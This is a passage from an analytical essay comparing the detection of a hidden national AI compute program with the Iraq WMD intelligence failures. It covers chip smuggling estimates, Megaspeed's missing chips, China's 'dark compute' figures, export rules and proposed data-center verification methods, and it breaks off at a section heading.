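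Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace much of the 4.5 million, leaving about a million chips with no known owner. They treat this as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster, which would reach that size only if someone collected every untraced chip in the world and installed them all together. An assessor who reported this limit as an estimate would repeat the mistake made with the growth media.

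It may not be a reliable upper limit for every kind of hidden program. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* tracks who owns chips, but not where they are or what they are used for. A government could run a secret project on chips that a well-known company had bought openly. China's 1.12 million H100-equivalents would be enough for 11 projects of the minimum size, without any smuggled or missing chips.

The errors in the account are also large compared with the hidden program an assessor is looking for. Epoch AI estimates that Google's custom chips are equivalent to almost 4 million H100s, with a range of 3.1 to 4.5 million. The width of that range is 14 times the minimum size of a hidden program, and it covers only one company's chips. When an assessor subtracts known holdings from a world total, an error about Google's chips changes the number left over for everyone else.

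Epoch AI counts most chips when the seller delivers them to its immediate customer. That customer may be a company that assembles servers, so chips may be counted weeks or months before they are used. Some chips also disappear from use without leaving a record. They can break or burn out, and ChinaTalk's estimate of China's computing doesn't subtract broken chips. A company that threw away 10,000 old chips and kept no receipt would have a permanent gap in its account, much as Iraq did.

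### How many chips smugglers brought into China

Smuggled chips are a more promising place to look for a hidden program because someone has already hidden them. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) uses indictments and press investigations to count about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents, in alleged smuggling cases from 2024 and 2025.

Two cases account for almost 90 percent of that total. About 141,000 H100-equivalents come from an indictment of employees of Supermicro, an American server maker. Prosecutors allege that they sent $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips to a front company that passed them on to China. The indictment explicitly places only $510 million worth in China, though other passages suggest that at least half the chips got there. Another 111,000 come from Megaspeed, a cloud computing company in Singapore, whose missing chips may never have gone to China.

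The smaller cases are better documented but add little to the total. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips diverted to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million in total, around half a percent of the amount in the Supermicro indictment.

To estimate total smuggling, an assessor has to guess what share of it has been detected. The table divides the 282,000 by several possible detection rates.

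| Share of smuggling that has come to light | Implied total, H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| 80% | 350,000 |
| 60% | 470,000 |
| 25% | 1.1 million |
| 10% | 2.8 million |

The total changes by a factor of eight, although the known cases stay the same. Epoch AI uses a median detection rate of 25 percent and a 90 percent range of 10 to 80 percent, though a note to its report gives the top of the range as 60 percent. It based the rate partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, where investigators detect 25 to 33 percent of cases. That seems reasonable in the absence of better evidence, but nobody has measured the rate for chips.

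An analyst who believes that China is very good at hiding things will choose a low detection rate and therefore estimate a large number of hidden chips. Someone may then cite that estimate as evidence that China is hiding a lot. That would count the same belief twice, as in the Fallujah II example.

Epoch AI's published median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That range is much narrower than the table's range of 350,000 to 2.8 million, and it starts lower.

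Epoch AI discounts some of the allegations. It assumes that between half and all of the Supermicro chips reached China, and between none and all of Megaspeed's missing ones. It also subtracts about 20 percent for inaccurate reports. Middle values for these discounts reduce the 282,000 to roughly 150,000. Dividing that by 25 percent gives about 600,000, fairly close to the 530,000 from Epoch AI's full model for this method.

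The total of 2.8 million is also unlikely because it requires both that every allegation is true and that nine tenths of smuggling went unnoticed. Instead of combining extremes, Epoch AI ran many simulations, each with different random values for the uncertain inputs, and reported the range that contained the middle 90 percent of results. For diversion alone, this range was 180,000 to 1.6 million.

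Epoch AI made a second estimate by multiplying the number of gray-market sellers in China by how much each might sell. This gave a median of 700,000 and a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million. In the last step, it averaged random results from the two methods, giving more weight to the first. This narrowed the range further, because an average is less likely to be extreme than a single result. For example, two dice average 1 on only one throw in 36, while a single die shows a 1 on one throw in six.

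That is a fair reason for more confidence if the two methods make unrelated mistakes. But these two share several cases, and both depend on what reporters and prosecutors managed to find. If smugglers have a large channel that neither group has noticed, both estimates will be too low, and averaging them won't correct the error. The true uncertainty is probably somewhat wider than the published range.

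Other estimates are similar but not independent either. ChinaTalk puts the total at 452,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 194,000 to 1.3 million, and takes its figure for 2024 from an earlier CNAS study that also influenced Epoch AI's estimate. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 when the Supermicro case became public. A new case suggests there was more smuggling than people thought, but it may also mean that investigators are catching a larger share, in which case the estimate of what remains hidden shouldn't rise so much.

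If the 660,000 figure is exactly right, it would be enough for six or seven hidden programs of the minimum size, but most of the chips are probably scattered among ordinary customers. Sellers told reporters about orders of 200 or 300 chips, and one described an order of 2,000. Epoch AI estimates that about 82 percent of smuggled chips pass through gray-market dealers. The other 18 percent, or about 120,000 H100-equivalents, go directly to users who arrange their own smuggling. A secret state project would more likely use this route than buy from dealers who talk to reporters, but it would need nearly all of these chips to reach the minimum size.

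### Megaspeed's missing 50,000

Megaspeed's unaccounted-for chips are the closest parallel in AI so far to Iraq's missing growth media. According to press reports quoted by Epoch AI, the company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia catalogued equipment equal to about 86,000 chips at Megaspeed's sites, which leaves about 50,000 unaccounted for. Epoch AI assumes that most of these are B200s, so together they would have the computing power of about 111,000 H100s. That would be enough to supply a hidden program from this one company's missing chips alone.

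Nvidia says the missing hardware was in storage. Stanciuc (2026), in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*, reports that Nvidia first told Bloomberg in mid-November 2025 that everything was where it should be. In December, Nvidia said it had checked more warehouses and found the missing hardware there, but it did not say how many chips it found. Nvidia also told the US government that it had visited eight data center operators, but two of them said they had no Megaspeed hardware.

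Nvidia says it banned sales to Megaspeed in June 2025, but Malaysian trade records show that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 advanced Nvidia chips that November. If the total of 136,000 includes these chips, they could also explain about a third of the missing 50,000, since one would not expect newly arrived chips to be installed yet.

American officials have been investigating Megaspeed since 2024 and checked the company in person with the Singapore authorities in June 2025, according to CNA's *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) reports that the Justice Department is now leading a criminal investigation. This makes smuggling a serious possibility, but it does not establish that smuggling happened, and it is even weaker evidence of who would have received the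 chips.

An assessor should consider at least three explanations. The chips could be in warehouses, a dealer could have sold them to many Chinese companies, or one secret project could have them all. Each would leave the same gap of 50,000, so an assessor can't use the size of the gap to choose among them. A reliable list of serial numbers from the warehouses could help, as could evidence of where the chips went next, such as a dealer in China selling servers that Megaspeed had imported.

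### "Dark compute" and the factor of 6,000

In April 2026, The Star's *China’s dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026), reprinted from the South China Morning Post, reported a much larger gap. China's industry ministry had put the country's AI computing power at 1,882 exaflops, where an exaflop is a billion billion calculations per second. This was more than 6,000 times China's total on the Top500, a ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers. Some experts called the difference a possible "dark pool" of computing.

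The article explains most of the problem with the comparison. The ministry counted the simple, low-precision calculations that AI uses, while the Top500 counts more demanding ones. By the Top500 standard, 1,882 exaflops is roughly 120 to 230, which reduces the gap from 6,000 times to about 400 to 700 times.

The rest of the gap exists mostly because the Top500 ranks individual supercomputers whose owners choose to submit them, and Chinese owners have stopped submitting their best machines. The list was not designed to estimate the total computing power of a country's AI data centers.

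A better check is to convert the ministry's figure into H100-equivalents. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao 2025) gives an earlier Chinese national total in 16-bit calculations, and an H100 does about 10¹⁵ of these a second. If the ministry used the same precision in 2026, its 1,882 exaflops equals about 1.9 million H100s. ChinaTalk had estimated the computing inside China at about 1.8 million H100-equivalents by adding up legal imports, smuggled chips and domestic production.

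So the official figure is close to what outsiders had already estimated, and there may be no hidden pool of chips. The match could be partly luck, because the ministry may have counted different chips, and with 8-bit calculations the figure would be nearer 0.9 million. Either way, an assessor who took the 6,000 seriously would have mistaken a difference between two definitions for a vast hidden program. This error would be even easier to make than the one with Iraq's bombs, where both documents counted the same thing.

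### Counting chips at the factory

Inspectors looking for hidden AI computing have one advantage over those who worked in Iraq, because very few companies can make advanced chips. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors and dominates the packaging that joins them to their memory. Three companies make that memory, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Many companies sell growth media or aluminum tubes, so UNSCOM had no similarly convenient place to count them.

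If governments tracked every new chip from the factory to its data center, they would notice a missing chip within months, rather than years later through a discrepancy between old documents. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this to work even for small numbers of chips. But tracking would cover only new chips. For the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents already sold, governments would have to rely on declarations and incomplete sales records, as inspectors did in Iraq in 1991. The old stock would matter less each year as newer chips replaced it.

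For now, factory counts give a good estimate of how many chips companies have made but a much poorer one of where those chips are, because the record of a chip can end each time it is resold. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's biggest SEA customer exposes the limits of US AI export controls* explains that Nvidia sells most of its data center chips through distributors and other intermediaries.

China also makes its own chips, and outsiders can't inspect those factories. The table gives ChinaTalk's estimate of all the computing available to China.

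| Source | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

A second ChinaTalk analysis worked backward from the needs of Chinese AI models and also estimated about 2.8 million. The writers didn't compare notes until both had finished, so the agreement is somewhat reassuring, but they claim only to be right within a factor of ten.

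The figure for Chinese-made chips comes largely from company reports. Several of the makers plan to sell shares to the public, which would require them to disclose more. But a state that wanted chips for a secret project could have a factory leave them out of its reports, and there would be no foreign customs records to reveal the omission. About 700,000 of the 904,000 H100-equivalents come from Huawei. The other 200,000, twice the minimum for a hidden program, come from smaller makers such as Alibaba and Baidu. Epoch AI's careful count leaves these chips out of its "China" category, which covers Nvidia, AMD and Huawei, for reasons unrelated to secrecy.

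### Computing rented abroad

The largest item in the table is chips that Chinese companies rent in data centers outside China, especially in Southeast Asia, and use over the internet. This was generally legal under the export rules in force until November 2026, so a Chinese company could use advanced chips without buying or smuggling any. An assessor who traced every chip to its owner would find a cloud company in Malaysia or Singapore and might not learn who the customer was.

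ChinaTalk doubts that China could use this computing for large training runs because of delays in sending data over long distances. That seems wrong, because the chips in a training run mostly exchange data with one another inside the data center, so the customer's distance matters little. A better reason for doubt is that a foreign landlord can see how much power a customer uses, answer questions from American officials and switch the machines off, so a state that wanted to keep its work secret would probably prefer to use chips at home.

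In November 2026 the US government moved to control this kind of rental. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) said the new rule was meant to stop customers from evading export restrictions by using data centers in third countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule took effect on November 19. It requires a license for advanced chips used in data centers that provide "significant" computing to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China. It also requires licenses to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned operations.

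License applications should give the government a better idea of who rents what. As with the first regular pictures of Al Musayyib, much of what officials find may have been happening already.

The rule will also give ordinary Chinese companies a new reason to hide what they rent. Renting chips in Malaysia through a shell company would have been fairly suspicious in 2025, when companies could legally rent openly and had less reason to hide it. From 2027 it will be weaker evidence of a secret AGI project, because companies without such a project will also use shell companies to hide their rentals.

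## Checking on site: inspections, the trailers and AI workloads

Many of the doubts about Iraq's plants, trucks and purchases would have been easier to settle on site. Hans Blix, the head of UNMOVIC, said in DW's *Blix Speaks of Personal Anger over Iraq* that satellites see roofs but not "what's going on under the roofs". UN inspectors could go in and look during the last sixteen weeks before the war.

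### Sixteen weeks of inspections

In November 2002 the Security Council adopted resolution 1441, which gave the inspectors stronger powers. According to the United Nations, the resolution also gave Iraq 30 days to declare all its weapons programs, along with any chemical, biological and nuclear work that it said was civilian. Iraq handed over more than 12,000 pages with little new information about weapons.

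UNMOVIC's inspectors started work on November 27 and left on March 18. Arms Control Today's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003* counts 731 inspections at 411 sites, including 88 that inspectors had never visited before. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) made another 237 inspections at 148 sites.

In UNMOVIC's *Twelfth quarterly report of the Executive Chairman* (2003), Blix described the first three months of inspections. The inspectors never gave notice, and Iraq almost always gave them prompt access. They saw no convincing evidence that the Iraqis had known they were coming. At each site they worked out what every building was for, checked equipment that earlier inspectors had tagged, took samples and questioned the staff. At some sites they used ground-penetrating radar to look for buried rooms. They collected more than 200 chemical and 100 biological samples and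 had tested three quarters of them by the end of February. All the results were consistent with what Iraq had declared.

The inspectors did find some banned items. Iraq's Al Samoud 2 missile could fly farther than the 150 km limit, and the inspectors supervised the destruction of about 70. They also found 14 empty rocket warheads designed for chemical agent, and Iraq reported four more. Blix asked the Security Council whether these were part of a larger hidden arsenal or remnants of an old one. In June 2003, in Arms Control Today's *Interview with Hans Blix*, he leaned toward the view that they were remnants.

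The inspectors also confirmed part of Iraq's claim that in 1991 it had destroyed and buried 157 bombs built to carry biological agent. UNSCOM had already dug up the remains of 24, and new excavations accounted for another 104, including two whose liquid contents tested positive for anthrax. That left 29 unaccounted for. The bomb fragments also couldn't show how much agent Iraq had made or destroyed, so the larger question about anthrax stayed open.

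Interviews went less well. The inspectors asked for 54 private interviews with Iraqi scientists and got 14. Blix thought interviewing the people who had carried out the 1991 destruction was the most promising way forward, but warned that their fear of the government made anything they might say less credible.

Blix (2003) reported in his June *Notes for the briefing of the Security Council* that the inspectors had never found evidence that Iraq had continued or resumed its programs. He added that this didn't prove the missing items were gone.

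### What London and Washington made of the results

Governments that were sure Iraq had weapons could tell the inspectors where to look, and about a dozen supplied information. The Iraq Inquiry (2016), the official British investigation of the war, records that the UK passed on about 30 pieces of intelligence covering 19 sites. According to Arab News, Blix later said that his inspectors had checked around three dozen sites named by British and American intelligence. Blix told the IAEA that they had found something relevant at only three of these sites: some nuclear documents, missile engines and some of the empty warheads.

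If one in ten of these tips had correctly identified a site with hidden weapons, and inspectors were certain to find weapons at such a site, the chance of finding none at 36 sites would have been 0.9³⁶, or about 2 percent. The results were therefore strong evidence that the tips were bad, but weaker evidence about Iraq as a whole, because weapons could have been somewhere nobody had named. Blix said in 2010 that people who were "100 percent certain" the weapons existed had "less than zero percent knowledge" of where they were, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Hans Blix says US and Britain relied on flawed information*.

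British officials drew a different conclusion. On February 6, 2003, Blix told the prime minister, Tony Blair, that his next report might have to say the inspectors had found no such weapons. Blair's foreign policy adviser, David Manning, replied that the government was confident of its judgments, and that any difficulty in finding the weapons arose because Saddam Hussein was not cooperating. Six days later the office of the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, told Manning that few British tips had led to anything. It still considered the inspections a success of a kind, because they had often turned up something else Iraq was concealing and so "revealed the Iraqi game".

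The Iraq Inquiry concluded that Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, which writes the government's agreed intelligence assessments, should have formally reconsidered its judgments after Blix's February 14 report, or at the latest after his March 7 report. Neither the committee nor the policymakers examined the possibility that Iraq no longer had any weapons.

Colin Powell treated the inspections mainly as something Iraq was evading. The Iraq Inquiry notes that nine days after Powell's presentation to the Security Council, Blix told the Council that the satellite images of sites supposedly cleaned up before inspections could have another explanation. Blix was also surprised by how many American soldiers expected to find chemical weapons as soon as they entered Iraq. He attributed this mostly to Americans paying little attention to years of reports from UN inspectors.

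On the day he met Blair, Blix told the British foreign secretary that in his personal judgment Iraq had weapons programs. He also came close to reporting that some anthrax remained, but decided against it after going through the evidence with UNMOVIC's scientists and finding that it wasn't compelling. His prior belief was probably similar to Blair's, but he kept it separate from what his inspectors had found.

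More time for inspections would have helped. Writing for the Carnegie Endowment in 2004, Blix argued that further inspections could have covered every site the agencies suspected and would have found nothing, which would have made it harder to launch the war. He seems right about those sites, but further inspections would not have resolved the long list of missing items, because Iraq had no records to account for them.

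### Curveball's mobile factories

The October 2002 estimate said that Iraq had mobile factories for biological weapons, and UNMOVIC looked for them. Nearly all the agencies' information about these factories came from one Iraqi chemical engineer, code-named Curveball, who had left Iraq and was talking to a foreign intelligence service. That service wouldn't let American officers question him. It sent its notes to the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service, which distributed almost 100 reports from him between January 2000 and September 2001.

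According to the *Case Study*, the DIA office that handled the reports did not try to find out whether Curveball was telling the truth. It saw itself as a conduit and left that job to the analysts. But the analysts could judge only whether the story was consistent and technically possible. American contractors reproduced the design Curveball described and confirmed that it would work. This showed that someone could build a germ factory on a truck, but it did not show that Iraq had done so.

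In 2001 two foreign services noticed a more serious problem. Satellite images showed a wall across the route that Curveball said trailers took at one site. Analysts discounted this because the rest of the story seemed plausible, and speculated that the wall was temporary and meant to fool satellites.

American officials had other warnings about Curveball. One who met him in May 2000 thought he had a terrible hangover, and was surprised that he spoke excellent English, since the foreign intelligence service had said he spoke none. In autumn 2002 a representative of that service told a CIA officer that Curveball had had a nervous breakdown and might be making things up.

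CIA officers debated the matter at a meeting on December 19, 2002. One pointed out that the supposed corroboration showed only that Curveball had been to certain places, not that he knew of any weapons work there. The CIA's main analyst on the subject, whose view prevailed, answered that the reports were detailed, technically accurate and supported by another source.

Three other informants had each provided a single report of mobile facilities. One later retracted it. The DIA warned in May 2002 that another was a fabricator but never recalled his report, so analysts began using it again two months later. In February 2003 Powell told the Security Council that four sources supported the claim and that "we know" Iraq had at least seven mobile factories.

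The number of Curveball's reports made the case look stronger than it was. Reports from one man are probably all true or all false together, so later ones add little to the first few. A hundred strangers independently describing the same truck would be stronger evidence, because they are unlikely all to be lying.

UNMOVIC's inspectors searched for places where such trucks could connect to water, power and other services. They found no mobile factories. Iraq denied having any and gave them photographs of ordinary vehicles that might have started the rumor.

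### Two trailers and two explanations

In spring 2003, after the invasion, American and allied forces found two trailers in northern Iraq that carried a large metal tank, pipes and equipment for collecting gas. That May, the CIA and the DIA concluded in a joint paper that the trailers were probably mobile plants for making biological agent. Curveball picked out parts in photographs that resembled the ones he had described. His identification added almost no evidence, because his own reliability was in question.

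Iraqis from the company that built the trailers said the army used them to make hydrogen for weather balloons, which artillery units release to measure the wind. The two agencies judged this would be a plausible cover story. They had dismissed Iraq's explanation of the aluminum tubes in the same way.

Other experts had already reached the opposite conclusion. The Washington Post reported in 2006 that the Pentagon had sent nine American and British specialists to examine the trailers. All nine concluded that the trailers had nothing to do with biological weapons, and their first report arrived in Washington the day before the agencies published theirs.

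The dispute was about equipment because the two uses require different kinds. A crew can make hydrogen in the field by mixing aluminum with water and caustic soda in a tank, then cooling the gas that bubbles off and compressing it into cylinders. A crew growing bacteria for a weapon needs to sterilize the tank, normally with steam, so that other germs don't take over, and needs a safe way to draw off the liquid at the end.

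The trailers had what a crew would need to make hydrogen. They had no equipment for steam sterilization and no easy way to get liquid out of the tank. The agencies' paper could explain each of these facts separately. The gas equipment might have captured telltale fumes, and the missing equipment might have been on other trailers that nobody had found. But each explanation added an assumption that wasn't needed if the trailers made hydrogen for balloons.

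An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose an analyst is 90 percent sure that the trailers are germ factories. Of mobile germ factories, 10 percent would have equipment for collecting gas and, independently, 10 percent would have no means of sterilizing the tank. Of hydrogen trailers, 95 percent would have the gas equipment and none could sterilize the tank. Finding the gas equipment and no means of sterilizing the tank is then 95 times as likely on a hydrogen trailer as on a germ factory, so the analyst should be only about 9 percent sure that these are germ factories. Listing features that *could* belong to a germ factory, such as a tank and a cooling system, can't produce this result, because hydrogen trailers have them too.

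In September 2004 the Iraq Survey Group judged that Iraq had "almost certainly designed and built" the trailers exclusively to generate hydrogen. By then American forces had held the trailers for more than a year.

UNMOVIC had asked Iraq about its mobile systems, but none of the photographs it received looked like these trailers. Blix found this puzzling, but suggested that Iraqi officials might not have thought of a balloon-filling truck as dual-use. The omission could therefore have been either an attempt to hide a germ factory or an innocent oversight.

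### What an inspector would see in a data center

An inspector in a data center would have a harder time than the specialists who examined the trailers. Counting the racks, reading the serial numbers on the chips and following the cables would establish whether the building held AI chips and roughly how many, which overhead images often can't. But the same chips can train a model or run one, so the inspector couldn't look for a missing part that would indicate their use, like the steam equipment missing from the trailers.

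What the chips are doing depends on numbers in their memory that change millions of times a second. The owner could make a control-room screen show the inspector anything, and could edit the logs. Inspectors could get around this by copying the memory and studying it, but no government or company is likely to allow that, because it would give a rival the model and customers' private data.

Researchers have therefore looked for ways to check a computation without revealing it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the problem into confirming that declared work is what the owner says it is and confirming that there is no undeclared work at known or hidden sites. A full check of one site might go as follows.

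Inspectors begin with a list of the site's chips. They count the chips, then install cameras to make sure none leave. Scher and Thiergart think this could start immediately if governments gave inspectors access.

The owner then keeps a register of every job, with the chips it used, its code, its data and its results. Devices called network taps copy the traffic on the cables between machines and compute a hash of it, a short number that changes completely if anyone alters even one character of the data. The inspectors receive only the hashes, while the data stays on site. They learn nothing about the work at this point, but they would notice if the owner later changed the record.

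Next, the inspectors choose some jobs at random and ask for the original data. A computer that both sides trust checks the data against its fingerprint, runs the declared calculation again and compares the results. The sample can be small, whatever the size of the site. If 1 percent of the declared computing were false, the chance that 300 random checks would all miss it is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. The inspectors should sample by chip time rather than by job, because otherwise the owner could hide a month of secret training in a single entry among millions of short ones.

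Last, they check for undeclared use by comparing the computing they can explain with the computing the site could have done:

**unexplained chip-hours = number of chips × hours − verified chip-hours**

A site with 100,000 H100s has 72 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. If verified jobs account for 70 million, the remaining 2 million would be enough for about 3 × 10²⁴ operations at the training rate used earlier. The inspectors could rule out a secret run of 10²⁶ operations at that site that month, but not one of 10²⁴, the strictest proposed limit.

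This is a material balance like those in Iraq, and as there, a gap in it doesn't prove a violation. The missing 2 million hours might be due to idle time, repairs or a faulty meter.

There may also be ways to prevent training instead of detecting it. Scher and Thiergart suggest connecting chips in groups of, say, 128 and sharply limiting the data that can pass between groups. A group that answers users' questions sends out only text, which is very little data, while groups that train a large model together have to keep exchanging updates to it. For a model with a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), a full update at one byte per parameter is a terabyte, which would take about 28 hours to send through a link limited to 10 megabytes a second. Methods that send smaller or less frequent updates would make the limit less effective, and nobody yet knows by how much for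 the largest models.

Even a perfect check would cover only what inspectors had decided to look for. They might confirm that a site did no training and spent the whole month running finished models, without knowing whether those models were serving customers or designing the next generation of AI. Re-running the declared calculation would confirm that it took place, but someone would still have to judge what it was for.

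### What is ready and what is not

The table summarizes how the two papers rate the main methods.

| Method | Could it start soon? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips and installing cameras | Yes, with access | Shows nothing about use |
| Interviews and whistleblower programs | Yes, fairly simple | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Network taps | After more development; inspectors could add some versions to existing chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
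| Power sensors with sampled re-running | No | Needs computers that both sides trust, and tests for records faked to pass |
| Security features built into chips | Some versions already exist | A rival may not trust the manufacturer; old chips may need replacing |

Baker and colleagues found a plausible way to address every problem they identified. They think governments could eventually have six largely independent kinds of check, the sixth being ordinary spying, but they expect that a state could get around the technical ones until researchers make substantial progress. Scher and Thiergart are also hopeful overall, although they say the vast majority of the methods they reviewed still need years of research.

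It is hard to choose whose computer should run the comparison, because the owner will worry that the inspectors' computer leaks secrets, and the inspectors will worry that the owner's gives false results. A cryptographic method called a zero-knowledge proof might solve this by letting the owner prove that a calculation was correct without showing the data to anyone. In early tests on small models, though, producing the proof took over a million times as much computing as the calculation itself. That might be tolerable if inspectors needed proofs for only a tiny sample.

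For now, the most practical methods are the ones UNMOVIC used, which were counting things, taking records and interviewing people. Interviews may work better for AI than they did in Iraq, because a large training run needs many engineers and some of them might be willing to talk. In a country that punishes leaks severely, an assessor would have to discount what the engineers said, as Blix did.

### When an honest calculation doesn't repeat

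Another problem with re-running is that an honest owner can fail the test. Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the answer. Suppose a machine keeps only four digits. If it adds 0.4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,000.4 to 1,000, and adding another 0.4 gives 1,000 again. But if it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 1,000 gives 1,000.8, which rounds to 1,001.

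AI chips split long sums into parts and add them in whatever order is fastest, which can depend on how many users' requests they are handling at once. A different order can round the result slightly differently. A language model builds its answer a piece at a time, so if a rounding difference changes one word early on, everything after it may change too.

Inspectors could accept results that nearly match, but a cheater could exploit that tolerance. They could instead require software that always adds in the same order, or that records enough detail to reproduce the order later. This would remove most of the mismatches, but it would slow the computation or require more record-keeping. A few mismatches would remain, because hardware sometimes fails and stray radiation occasionally flips a digit in memory.

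Even a low rate of false mismatches could be a problem. If one sample in 10,000 fails to match when the owner is honest, and inspectors check 1,000 samples a day at each of 300 data centers, they will get about 30 false mismatches a day. Treating each mismatch as a violation would soon destroy the agreement, but dismissing them all as glitches would be just as bad, since a cheater could then pass off real violations as glitches.

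The inspectors would need to measure the normal error rate before the agreement began, and both sides would need to decide in advance how to handle a mismatch. Repeating the calculation on another machine would be a sensible first step, because a mismatch should disappear if a random fault caused it but recur if the record was false. UNMOVIC had no comparable baseline for old warheads, so when it found a dozen empty ones, nobody could say how many an honest but disorganized army would have overlooked.

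### No resolution 1441 for AI

Iraq let the inspectors in because it had lost one war, the Security Council had ordered it to, and American troops gathering nearby threatened another. No state has accepted comparable inspection of its AI computing, and nobody can impose it on the United States or China. Both papers are about agreements that governments might make.

So an assessor who suspects a hidden AI program today can't send anyone to look. If the United States wanted inspectors in Chinese data centers, it would presumably have to let Chinese inspectors into American ones, and companies in both countries would object to the risk to their secrets.

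Without an agreement, refusing to admit inspectors is weak evidence of a hidden program, since a state protecting only commercial secrets would refuse too. Baker and colleagues point out that an agreement could make refusing to cooperate itself a violation, and a state that signed and then refused inspectors would look much more suspicious than one that had never signed.

Access is also more useful if it starts early. Chemical and biological work leaves traces that last for years. Inspectors found anthrax in bombs that Iraq had buried in 1991, and degraded nerve agent on the fragments of an old warhead. Iraq proposed testing the soil where it said it had poured away its anthrax, to show how much there had been. UNMOVIC's scientists doubted that this would work, but agreed to try.

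A finished computation leaves much less behind. The heat is gone within minutes, and the chips are unchanged. The trained model is a set of files that can fit on a drive smaller than a phone, even if it has a trillion parameters. If the owner moves the files and deletes the logs, inspectors who arrive a year later will find a room full of ordinary chips. They might still learn something from electricity bills or former employees, but they couldn't re-run work that nobody had recorded. Under an agreement that took effect in 2028, inspectors could learn a good deal about what a data center did from then on, but very little about what it had done in 2027.

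## Allowing for concealment when nothing is found

Without inspectors, an assessor has to search for a hidden AI program using satellite images, sales records and any available electricity data. The search may find nothing, either because there is no program or because the rival has hidden it well. When searches in Iraq found little, American analysts nearly always chose the second explanation.

### "Only a portion"

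In their October 2002 estimate, *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction*, the agencies judged that they were "seeing only a portion" of Iraq's efforts because of its "vigorous denial and deception". Denial means keeping information from an adversary, and deception means supplying false information. In the public version, which the Iraq Inquiry quotes, the CIA dropped the words "we judge" and stated as fact that "Baghdad hides large portions" of its weapons efforts. The Carnegie Endowment compared the two versions and concluded that the agencies had misrepresented their own intelligence.

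Analysts had good reason to expect deception, because Iraq had hidden a nuclear program and lied to inspectors for years. In *Why Intelligence Fails*, the political scientist Robert Jervis (2010) adds that Iraqi officials moved materials and records out the back door while inspectors arrived at the front. Analysts also knew that Iraq had learned concealment from the Soviet Union, which had hidden its own biological weapons program from the West.

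But according to Jervis, analysts assumed deception and never asked what they would expect to see if Iraq had nothing to hide. One CIA memo cited "years of fruitless searches" by UN inspectors as a sign that Iraq's mobile germ factories were "well hidden". The agencies judged that Iraq let inspectors back in during 2002 partly because it was confident it could fool them. At the Security Council, Powell played intercepted orders telling Iraqi bases to remove all traces of banned weapons. Those orders could have come from a government hiding weapons or from one trying to show it had none.

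The same assumption affected the nuclear estimates. According to the *Case Study*, the agencies thought in 1997 that Iraq would need five to seven years to make enough material for a bomb. They had no firm evidence that Iraq had started, but six years had passed since the Gulf War, and they could not be sure whether the starting point was "in the past or future". Iraq could therefore have been on the verge of success or at least five years away, and the lack of evidence did not narrow that range.

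### Why Saddam Hussein left doubt

PJ Media's *We Didn't Know Nothing* (2012) quotes the CIA's 2006 review of its mistakes, which concluded that most of what Iraq was saying by the end of 1995 was accurate and that analysts had not spent enough time considering whether Iraq had changed. Hussein Kamel, the weapons chief who fled to Jordan in 1995, had told his interviewers that Iraq had destroyed its old chemical and biological material and that the programs were moribund. Jervis is puzzled that the agencies paid so little attention to this, and that the public was told the opposite, that Kamel had said the programs were continuing.

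LobeLog's *Declassified CIA Document says Reasons for Iraqi deception about WMDs were misread* points out that Iraqi officials often acted as if they had something to hide when they did not. According to the Iraq Survey Group, whose explanation Jervis summarizes, Saddam Hussein needed the UN to believe that Iraq had disarmed, so that it would lift sanctions, but he also wanted Iran and his enemies at home to think he might still have the weapons. The group wrote that the regime "never resolved the contradiction" between these aims.

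Other reasons had little to do with weapons. Saddam Hussein feared that unlimited inspections would help the United States find and assassinate him. His government regarded any private meeting between a scientist and a foreigner as a security threat, and it didn't want to hand over records of its chemical attacks on Iran in case someone used them in a lawsuit. Scientists wouldn't account for some of the missing anthrax because they had dumped it near one of Saddam's palaces and were afraid he would find out.

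By late 2002 Saddam had also persuaded himself that the United States would not attack, because it already had the military presence it wanted in the region. According to The Vindicator's *The CIA misread Saddam*, he misread American intentions partly because he thought the CIA was much better at spying than it was. If he believed the CIA knew the truth about his weapons, he had less reason to worry about leaving doubt.

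Much of this account comes from interviews with Saddam Hussein and his aides in captivity, who may have made the policy sound more deliberate than it was. Jervis finds the policy hard to understand even in hindsight, since a bluff about weapons couldn't stop an American attack and Iran was not eager for another war. Even without settling the question, an assessor can conclude that obstruction was weaker evidence of weapons than it seemed, because a government with no weapons had several reasons to obstruct inspectors.

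### How far a failed search should move an opinion

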